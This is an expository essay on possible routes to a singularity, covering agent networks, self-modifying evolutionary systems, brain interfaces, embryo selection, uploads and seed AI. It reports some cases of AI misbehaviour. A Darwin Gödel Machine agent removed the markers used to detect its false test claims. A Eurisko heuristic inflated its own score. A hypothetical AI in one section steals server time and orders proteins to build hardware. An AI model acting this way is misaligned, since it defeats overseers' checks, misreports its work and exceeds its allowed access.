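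The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, proposed a test of a different property, consciousness. On their theory, consciousness depends on integrated information, roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently. A camera sensor with a million light detectors can take an enormous number of states, but each detector works alone. Cutting the sensor into a million pieces would lose no information, so its integrated information is zero. A network of nearly independent modules would also have a low value, however much computing it did. The theory is controversial, and a system could be superhumanly capable without being conscious. But the theory illustrates why a large network with many connections is not necessarily a unified whole.

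Vinge thought the pure Internet scenario was the most likely to leave people arguing about whether a singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, since ordinary objects would start to behave strangely.

A sceptic can object that better coordination is not a new mind. A large company can design an airliner, which no employee could do alone, but it does so through meetings, drawings and contracts between ordinary human minds. If such organisations count as superhuman minds, then superhuman minds are thousands of years old and the singularity is nothing special. Vinge came close to conceding that they do in his 2005 talk, where he said that humanity as a whole is already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

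Defenders of the network route can reply that a brain also works through coordination. Billions of neurons connected in the right way can understand a sentence, though no single neuron can. If coordination between mindless cells can produce a mind, it seems arbitrary to deny that coordination between people or programs could do the same. Defenders can add that if a network designs better networks at an accelerating rate, an intelligence explosion is under way whether or not anyone calls the network a mind.

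The second reply works for an intelligence explosion, because I. J. Good's argument requires only a system that is better than people at designing its successors, and a network could be that. The first reply is weaker because, although it shows that a network could be a mind, people exchange ideas through speech and text, which are slow and lose a lot of information, and they cannot copy each other's memories. Human institutions have improved enormously since the invention of writing without showing much sign of becoming unified agents. If a network does become a unified agent, programs will probably have to do most of the communicating.

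### General intelligence across many AI agents

AI companies now build systems in which several language models divide up a task, call software tools and send each other messages. These systems have revived Goertzel's idea in a more concrete form. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes the "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis, which says that a person's general abilities may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has them all. One agent might find data, a second analyse it and a third write code, while a fourth decides which of them to use.

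The paper is about safety, and its main point is that developers mostly test single models, so a group of models could acquire a dangerous ability without any of them failing a test. Tomašev and colleagues suggested confining agents to controlled markets, with rules for transactions, records for auditors and reputations that agents can lose. They argued that the hypothesis deserves serious attention but did not show that it is true.

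James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026) went further in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*. They argued that intelligence has always been social, so it is a mistake to describe the singularity as the arrival of one godlike mind. They expect the next explosion to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, and think it will need institutions more than better control of individual models. Their argument is appealing as history, but it doesn't settle whether these societies or single models will improve faster. If single models improve quickly enough, a society of weaker ones may be only a brief stage.

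*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

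These results fit Bostrom's point about problems that split into parts. They also count against the idea that simply adding agents and messages increases intelligence, because messages use up effort and errors can spread between agents. The experiments covered only small teams of 2025 models on four sets of tasks, so a large, well-organised network might still behave differently.

### Minds that nobody designed

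Artificial evolution does not require anyone to know how a mind works, because the programmer has to supply a test for solutions but not the solution itself. A program creates variations on existing candidates, for example by making random changes or by combining parts of two of them. It then scores each candidate on the test and keeps the better ones as the starting point for the next round.

In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher, used special hardware to evolve small neural networks very quickly. He planned to connect about 64,000 of them into an artificial brain that would control a robot kitten. He thought that evolution could produce circuits too complex for their makers to understand, and regarded this as a strength, since human understanding would no longer limit what people could build. The kitten's brain never worked. Goertzel called the project fascinating, but said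 that it had no well-articulated plan for getting from the hardware to real intelligence. Even with evolved networks, somebody still has to decide what each one should do.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used evolution mainly as evidence that engineers could build intelligent machines. He argued that evolution had produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, much as birds and insects had shown that heavy things can fly. He expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds in stages, from something like a lizard's to something like a person's. Engineers would do most of the designing, but he expected the robots to learn a good deal from experience.

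Vinge also thought a mind might surprise its makers. In his 1993 paper, he imagined researchers protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

Someone who understood nothing about minds could in principle run evolution again on a computer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) estimated the cost in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* They assumed a simulation of 10²⁵ neurons, a number meant to cover the nervous systems of all the animals alive at one time, most of which are insects and other small creatures. The simulation would cover a billion years of evolution, and the computer would have one year to run it. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, which gives

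10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ years of evolution per year of computing × 10³ operations per second = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Neuron models differ greatly in detail, and Shulman and Bostrom put the full range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. El Capitan, the fastest computer on the TOP500 list of November 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. A computer a thousand times faster would still be more than five billion times too slow to reach the bottom of the range.

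The estimate leaves out the possibly large amount of computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. But natural evolution was a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to disease, and a clever animal could still die by chance, in a flood for example. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, start from a partly designed brain and discard failures early. Nobody knows how much computation this would save, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing that simply repeating evolution is out of reach. It is of little use for judging searches that begin with a lot of human knowledge.

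Shulman and Bostrom also found a flaw in the argument from nature's success. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, the intelligent beings there would still find that evolution had produced them. So the fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth does not by itself show that it was likely to. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain observers.

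Shulman and Bostrom offered some ways to defend the argument. Octopuses and crows solve complicated problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses had become clever, so the bias affects this evidence much less. The evidence suggests that the step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extraordinarily hard. It doesn't show the same for the step to language and science, which as far as we know happened only once. They concluded that the objection loses some or all of its force, depending on disputed questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

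### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent evolutionary systems avoid most of this work by using a language model to propose the variations. Because the model has been trained on a great deal of human code, its changes are far more likely than random ones to be sensible.

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to an AI coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their agent consisted of a language model and a fairly small program that gave it tools for running commands and editing files.

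In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores or few offspring. The parent examined records of its own performance, proposed an improvement and edited its own code to produce a child. The system then tested the child on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Keeping weaker agents mattered because some of the best agents descended from ancestors that had scored worse than their own parents.

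After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Versions of the experiment without self-modification or without the archive did worse. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

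Selecting agents by their benchmark scores favors any change that raises the score, whether or not the designer wanted it, so it can produce agents that are good only at that benchmark. The improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a different one, so at least part of the gain was general. But in one experiment they asked an agent to stop falsely claiming that it had run its tests, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect false claims.

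The Darwin Gödel Machine could change its agent's tools, instructions and working procedure, but not the language model, the rules for choosing parent agents, or the tests. Most of the system's intelligence came from the language model, and better tools can improve a fixed model's performance only up to a point.

### AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve*, Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used evolution to find algorithms. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, code that scores each result automatically. Gemini models then propose edits, using earlier successful programs as examples. The evaluator scores the new programs, and a database keeps the good ones and enough varied ones to stop the search from settling too early.

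AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

Some of the results improved Google's own computing. A new scheduling rule recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another search made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

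AlphaEvolve could also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, but it could not rewrite the weights of the Gemini models or set the criteria for a good result. It works only where a computer can score the answer, as is possible for many questions in mathematics and engineering. Writing an evaluator for scientific theories is much harder, and writing one for general intelligence is harder still. Novikov and colleagues described the gains from the loop as moderate, and said that each cycle of the loop takes months because people have to train the next model before AlphaEvolve can use it.

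## Could it begin with enhanced or uploaded humans?

Human brains already have general intelligence, while nobody knows whether a network or an evolving program could develop it. Vinge therefore thought that intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than AI. In humans, he wrote, "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He expected that improving an existing mind would take less work than figuring out how it functions and then reproducing all of it in a machine.

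He used the term IA broadly, counting every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Besides the software for group work described earlier, he proposed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and computer access that does not tie people to one spot.

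Two of these proposals have since been tried. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, but chess programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds little. Smartphones have given billions of people computer access wherever they are and made them better informed, but this has not led to any obvious runaway improvement in smartphone design. So real gains from amplification can be temporary or fail to compound.

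The argument from the brain also has a gap. A person can use a better tool without knowing how neurons work, but changing the brain itself requires some of the understanding that Vinge hoped to skip, and how much it requires depends on the method.

### Interfaces

Vinge thought that direct links into the brain were feasible at low data rates. People learn flexibly, so surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. At eight bits per character, that is about 125 words a minute, a little slower than ordinary conversation, so the link would restore an ability that most people have.

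For a faster link, Vinge considered connecting to the optic trunk, the bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals from the eyes, which might allow about a million bits per second. Engineers would need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding new paths to the brain instead of using existing ones would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested that a grid of connections might work if it were present while the embryo's brain was forming, and proposed trying this in animals.

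A million bits per second is 125,000 characters a second, so a long book would arrive in about eight seconds, but nobody could read it that fast. The optic nerves already carry what the eyes see on a screen, so a link there would mostly replace the screen. A faster link would not improve understanding, which is the bottleneck for most purposes.

A machine could do some of the understanding. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea of a computer as a "neo-neocortex", which would supply processing power while the organic part supplied desires and goals. But the machine would then have to be intelligent, so building it would involve most of the difficulty of building an AI.

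People with better brain interfaces might design still better ones, but each round would take longer than it does with ordinary software. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and a new design tool can help its own makers within months. An implant takes years because it has to go through animal tests, surgery and clinical trials. If the interface has to grow with the brain, one round takes about two decades, because a child who receives it must grow up before designing the next one.

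In 2025, brain implants were still mostly meant to restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes, and its early users were people with paralysis who moved a cursor by thinking about it.

### Embryo selection

Biological enhancement could work through drugs, gene editing or selection, but embryo selection has the clearest numerical estimates. A couple produces several embryos through in vitro fertilisation. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a score from many genetic variants, each weakly correlated with intelligence. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score to implant.

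In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain over a random embryo is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The same calculation gives 18.8 points for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

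The assumption of 7.5 points is the weak part. A simple formula shows where it comes from:

gain = 15 × √(h/2) × m

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, h is the share of IQ differences in the population that the genetic score captures, and m is 1.54 for ten embryos. The formula divides by two because only about half of the genetic variation occurs between siblings. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to an h of 50%.

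Later estimates are lower. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen used evidence that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the differences in current test scores to calculate an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimated only about 6 points, even with the best possible predictor of this type. He put the accuracy of existing predictors of IQ at 4.9%, which gives less than 4 points in the formula. One reason to expect low figures is that some of the association between genes and test scores comes from family background, which embryos of the same couple share.

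Even a modest gain in IQ could matter if everyone had it. If everyone's IQ rose by 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, the proportion of people above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to about 1.3%. Having ten times as many exceptionally able people might speed up science a good deal, but it would not be a singularity by Vinge's definition, because people this able already exist.

People enhanced through embryo selection could work on the next enhancement, for example by finding better genetic predictors, but each round would take a generation. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would probably begin research around 2050, and that child's enhanced children would probably begin in the 2070s. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, with larger effects possible over several generations.

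They also discussed making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which could amplify the effect. Scientists could select an embryo, derive new eggs or sperm from its cells, combine these with others and select again, all without waiting for anyone to grow up. This would fit several generations of selection into a few years. However, the same unenhanced scientists would run every cycle, and the resulting person would still need two decades to become an adult, so the method would make the gain from each round of enhancement much larger without shortening the round.

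By 2025, companies in the United States were selling parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence, but the evidence above suggests that choosing embryos this way would add a few IQ points at most. Vinge had already concluded by 2010 that biological life "doesn't have legs" as a route to the singularity.

### Uploads

An upload is a software copy of a particular human brain, also called a whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based partly on an expert workshop in Oxford, divided the work into three steps:

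1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that each image element should measure about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. This destroys the brain.
2. **Translate.** Software traces every neuron through the slices, finds its synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons) and estimates how each of them behaves. The result is a database of the brain's parts and connections.
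3. **Simulate.** A computer applies rules for how the parts change from moment to moment, and connects the model to a simulated body and surroundings.

Brain emulation is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to understand how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that complete information about the brain's parts, plus the local rules that govern them, should be enough, even if the people running the emulation never learn why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. They accepted that researchers would need some understanding to know which data to collect.

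Whole brain emulation also depends on scale separation, which means that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, there must be a level whose behaviour does not depend on the finer details beneath it. Computers have such a level, since a programmer can copy a chip's logic without modelling its electrons. If brains have none, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Most of the workshop's participants expected one of three levels of detail to be enough. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time. The years are the earliest in which $1 million would buy that processing power, under fast and slow projections of computer progress.

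| What the model includes | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Also electrical states within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |

With a budget of $1 billion, the dates are 11 years earlier on the fast projection and 19 years earlier on the slow one. The slow projection then gives 2023 for the simplest level of detail, which needs 10¹⁸ operations per second. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed that speed in 2022, so the slow projection for processing power was about right. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if the middle level of detail suffices.

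Neuroscience is much further behind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found substantial progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running models. At the time of the report, researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains and were checking those of several larval zebrafish. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal mapped in this way, to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the roughly 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain would cost about $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

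A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a model needs, because it shows which neurons connect but little about how strongly they affect one another. Zanichelli and colleagues described inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and reported that no method had yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even for the worm, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists published in 1986, models in 2025 reproduced only specific behaviours. Computer clusters had run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a neuron-by-neuron wiring diagram, which does not yet exist for any human brain.

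Such a simulation is not an upload, and neither is a chatbot that imitates someone. Zanichelli and colleagues gave the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model would probably invent a plausible one. A true emulation would reproduce the processes in the brain that wrote the diary, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

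If uploading did work, uploads would be the best placed of the three to design their own successors. Neuroscientists could upload themselves and experiment on copies, changing one thing at a time and restoring a saved version when something went wrong, which surgeons can't do with a living brain. A round of improvement could take only as long as editing the software and testing the result, perhaps days or weeks, and less as the hardware got faster.

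Research on uploading might not get as far as an uploaded human, though. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful for AI. Engineers who learned how a piece of cortex works could build a machine that uses the same principle long before anyone could copy a whole person.

### How far would speed alone go?

An upload that merely ran faster would be what Vinge called weakly superhuman. At a millionfold speed-up, it would live through a year in about half a minute. Vinge thought such a mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 years of experience, so his guess seems safe for an unmodified human mind.

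That speed would also require a million times as much computing. For the simplest model in the table, this means 10²⁴ operations per second, or more than half a million computers like El Capitan. The first uploads might therefore run slowly. They would start fast only if scanning took so long to perfect that computers had by then become far more powerful than emulation requires.

Speed alone does not amount to strong superhumanity, Vinge's term for a better kind of mind. His example of a dog that gains no human insight from a thousand sped-up years is a good warning against treating speed as intelligence. But people, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn, build on it and study their own brains. A thousand years of human thought has produced a great deal, although it took many people who disagreed with one another. One sped-up person might keep returning to the same ideas, so a large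 team of varied uploads would be more likely to make progress.

Even that team would have to wait for the outside world. At a millionfold speed-up, a laboratory experiment that takes an hour would seem to last 114 years. Uploads would therefore make the fastest progress in mathematics, software and experiments on emulated brains. Through those brain experiments, they might find a way from weak to strong superhumanity.

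### Do the easy enhancements run out?

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Vinge's argument in 1998. He thought that many people were imagining an engineer who repeatedly makes herself 1% smarter, and assuming that the task stays equally hard as she improves. Suppose the first step takes a year. The second then takes 1/1.01 years, the third 1/1.01² years, and so on. The total is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + ... = 101 years,

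so she would pass through infinitely many improvements in about a century. But if each step is also 1% harder than the one before, every step takes a year and her intelligence grows at a steady exponential rate. If each is 2% harder, the steps take longer and longer.

Hanson thought the steps would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further years of study eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had in effect made engineers much smarter for decades, but chips had not improved any faster, because they had also become harder to design.

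The chip example counts heavily against interfaces, since it involves people using amplified abilities to build the next amplifier. It is less decisive for uploads. Hanson's cases all involve ordinary biological brains, whereas an upload would have no skull or body to limit its size and energy supply. Nobody has been able to try the easy changes to the brain's design, and there may be many. Hanson accepted that easy modifications to uploads could produce spurts of economic growth. The objection also concerns the long run. A few large gains could take a mind well beyond the human range before further gains became scarce. That would be enough for a singularity by the Singularity Institute's definition, though not for an intelligence explosion.

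### Is this route safer?

Many enthusiasts find IA comforting because, as Vinge explained, if people become smarter, they might find the singularity as easy to understand and steer as past technological revolutions. In 1993 he had hoped to reach the same conclusion but could not. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Evolution has left people with a habit of treating competition as deadly, so Vinge thought a creature built from nothing might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". In 2010 he still held that a sudden, extreme form of IA would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

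One reply is that we know what human motives are like, while a machine could have any motives. This is an advantage, but it is smaller for heavily edited minds. A change that improves someone's memory could also weaken their sympathy for others, and there would be no earlier cases to learn from.

Vinge himself replied differently, arguing that IA could proceed gradually. Enhanced people would then have time to notice mistakes, others could catch up, and something like humanity might keep guiding events. Embryo selection is slow enough for this, and implants probably are too. Uploads are the exception, because whoever owned the first good one could make as many copies as their computers could run.

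## How was a seed AI supposed to take off?

The builders of a seed AI would write it from the start to understand and rewrite itself. Researchers editing an upload, by contrast, have to work with an evolved design that has no documentation. In a 1999 mailing list message, Yudkowsky said he had invented the term "seed AI". He described a cycle in which the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this recursive self-improvement to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or could build new hardware through nanotechnology.

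### A program that knows what its parts are for

Yudkowsky published a half-finished version of the design in *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998) and expanded it in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). He then set out the argument more carefully in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002).

Reading the code is the easy part, since any program can open the file that contains its own instructions. A seed AI also has to know why the instructions are there. Yudkowsky distinguished four levels of this understanding:

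1. The AI can change code without changing the method that the code carries out.
2. It can change the method while keeping the purpose. For example, a stack is a store in which the last item in is the first one out. A programmer can build it as a chain of linked items or as a row of numbered slots, and the AI would know that both do the same job.
3. It can connect a piece of code with a simple measure of how much the code helps its thinking, such as how quickly it recalls a concept. It can then invent new methods and test them.
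4. It can trace how its code produces intelligence as a whole, so it can invent a new mental process and fit it in.

Even at the top level, the AI's inventions might be worse than what its programmers had already written.

Yudkowsky expected deliberate redesign to make improvements that evolution cannot. The genetic code has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare word would allow new kinds of protein, but it would also wreck existing ones throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Evolution can't coordinate simultaneous changes like these, which programmers make routinely.

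He thought an AI could have an advantage over human programmers too. People have a visual cortex but no equivalent for code, so he compared a programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. Builders could give an AI a sense for code, and it might then program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

However, he did not think that an unintelligent program could become intelligent by improving itself. He called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Most of the 2002 paper is about how to build a general intelligence, and the takeoff argument assumes that somebody has already done so.

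### Why doesn't a compiler take off?

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Suppose an optimising compiler takes ten minutes to compile itself and doubles the speed of whatever it compiles. The new compiler can do the same job in five minutes. But using it to compile the same source code again makes it no faster, because it applies the same optimisations and produces another copy of itself.

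The compiler became faster but no better at finding optimisations. In a comment under his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson that a process can feed its output back into itself and still be stuck for a billion years if that output is flat or bounded.

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky called a process strongly self-improving only if its results raise the intelligence that produces them. By that standard science is weakly self-improving, because knowledge makes more knowledge easier to find but the brains that find it have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. He concluded that the history of science cannot show how fast a seed AI would improve. It might improve faster than human culture has, but he accepted that a seed AI that starts out weak could also improve more slowly.

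The line between weak and strong is less clear in practice, because engineers use computers to design computers. A commenter on another of his 2008 posts, *Recursion Magic*, doubted that a worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better tools. If a person's tools count as part of the improver, people have been making that improver better for a long time.

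### From programmers' help to new hardware

In Yudkowsky's account, the programmers do nearly all the work at first and the AI's share then grows:

1. The AI is no more useful to its programmers than an ordinary optimising compiler.
2. It understands a few of its own components and improves them, using measures of success that the programmers supply. Very occasionally, a major advance by the programmers allows it to make a further improvement.
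3. It does a significant part of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all progress.
4. It makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.
5. Its changes match theirs and then outpace them.
6. It can continue without them. By the time it has used up the improvements it can see, it has become intelligent enough to see new ones.

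Yudkowsky ended his formal list at stage 4 because the later stages were taboo among AI researchers, but he still discussed them. He compared stage 6 to a ladder on which enough opportunities must be visible from each rung to reach the next. He had no idea where this stage would begin or how fast progress would be after it.

Stages 5 and 6 are easy to confuse. An AI could make twice as many improvements as its programmers but still depend on them for the ideas that open up new areas, and so would stall soon after they left. J. Storrs Hall made a related point in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). If people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can presumably build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit.

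Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to stay near the human level for long. He argued that human intelligence is just the first level at which a species could develop science, so it would be a strange coincidence if an obstacle to AI lay exactly there. This is a good argument against a permanent barrier at the human level, but a weaker one for passing it quickly, because progress could be slow over a wide range of intelligence that includes ours.

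In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described an AI that would start by rewriting its own code and buying or stealing time on many more servers. It could make these early gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. When the gains ran out, it would be intelligent enough to invent new hardware. It would email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, use the proteins to build molecular machinery, and use the machinery to build much faster processors.

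The final step, developing nanotechnology, is the most speculative. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) guessed that a superintelligent AI with a small laboratory would need a couple of days to develop full nanotechnology, and two weeks at most. He added that he was no expert and could be completely wrong. Like a sped-up upload, the AI would have to wait for its experiments to finish. But a seed AI might become superintelligent without nanotechnology if better software and more servers were enough.

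### When does one improvement set off another?

Yudkowsky compared a seed AI's self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In his comparison, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, and an intelligence explosion would need k to be greater than one.

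Suppose programmers make 100 improvements and then stop. The table shows how many improvements of the same size the AI makes in later rounds.

| Round | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the programmers) | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 673 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11,739 |

The speed of the growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. When k is 1.1, the number of improvements per round grows tenfold in about 24 rounds. That is less than a month if each round takes a day, but 48 years if each takes two years. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from fission products that took a while to break down. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled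 every tenth of a second. An AI's software changes would act quickly, like the immediate neutrons, while new chip factories would take longer, like the delayed ones.

Below the threshold, the neutron level in Fermi's reactor rose each time his team pulled a control rod out another step, then levelled off. An AI with k below 1 would similarly multiply the improvements its programmers made, but only while they kept working. Each of their improvements would result in a total of two, counting the original, if k were 0.5, ten if it were 0.9 and a hundred if it were 0.99. AI research could therefore speed up enormously while still depending on people. For a while, this would be hard to tell apart from the start of an explosion.

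*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a process capable of real progress should either flatline or run away when applied to itself, and almost never advance at a human pace. This is reasonable if k is constant and could take any value, since few values are close to 1. But improvements, unlike uranium atoms, are not all alike, and if the AI finds the easiest ones first, k will fall as it proceeds. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of uranium would make his reactor critical, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can make such a calculation for intelligence.

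### Eurisko

The best-known early program that modified its own methods was Eurisko, which the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Lenat stored these rules in the same format as the concepts they applied to, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or itself. The program scored each heuristic by how useful its results had been.

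In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to enter a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. The program simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. The resulting large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships looked odd but won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

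Eurisko could modify its own heuristics, but this did not lead to runaway self-improvement. Its scoring system could also be exploited, and one heuristic earned a high score just by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics.

Lenat partly blamed the way he had represented knowledge. AM, his earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts, made small changes to short pieces of code in the language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so the changed code often still meant something. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. He also came to think that such programs contained too little knowledge about the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky argued in *Recursion Magic* that Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of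 the possibilities in a search. The two explanations are compatible, but Yudkowsky's is partly circular, because "insight" is to some extent a name for whatever Eurisko was missing.

Mike Perry got a similar result with a simpler program in his 1984 doctoral work. One copy of the program altered a second copy and tested it on puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The improved copy then made the next round of alterations. After two or three rounds, the program could find nothing more to improve, as expected when k is below 1. Perry's program had only a few tricks, so this is weak evidence about a more capable one.

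The evidence from Eurisko is limited. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that critics had disputed the results of Lenat's programs, and that those results may have been mildly exaggerated. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, complained that as far as its author knew, nobody had seriously tried to reproduce the results.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Eurisko kept the changes that seemed to help, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, wanted proof that a change would help. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that works on its ordinary task while another part of it searches for such proofs. The programmer supplies a formula for scoring outcomes, called a utility function, and axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code and the environment.

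The program searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to look for a better one. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. A program that accepted every small gain might block a larger one, so the proof has to compare the rewrite with further searching. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms.

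*Seed AI*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, calls the Gödel machine a rigorous specification of a seed AI, but nobody knows how to make it practical, because useful proofs are so hard to find. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that the core of a small operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took around twenty person-years. Improvements in intelligence don't come with a specification. Whether a change will make a program better at chemistry depends on chemistry, so a proof would be only as reliable as its axioms about the world.

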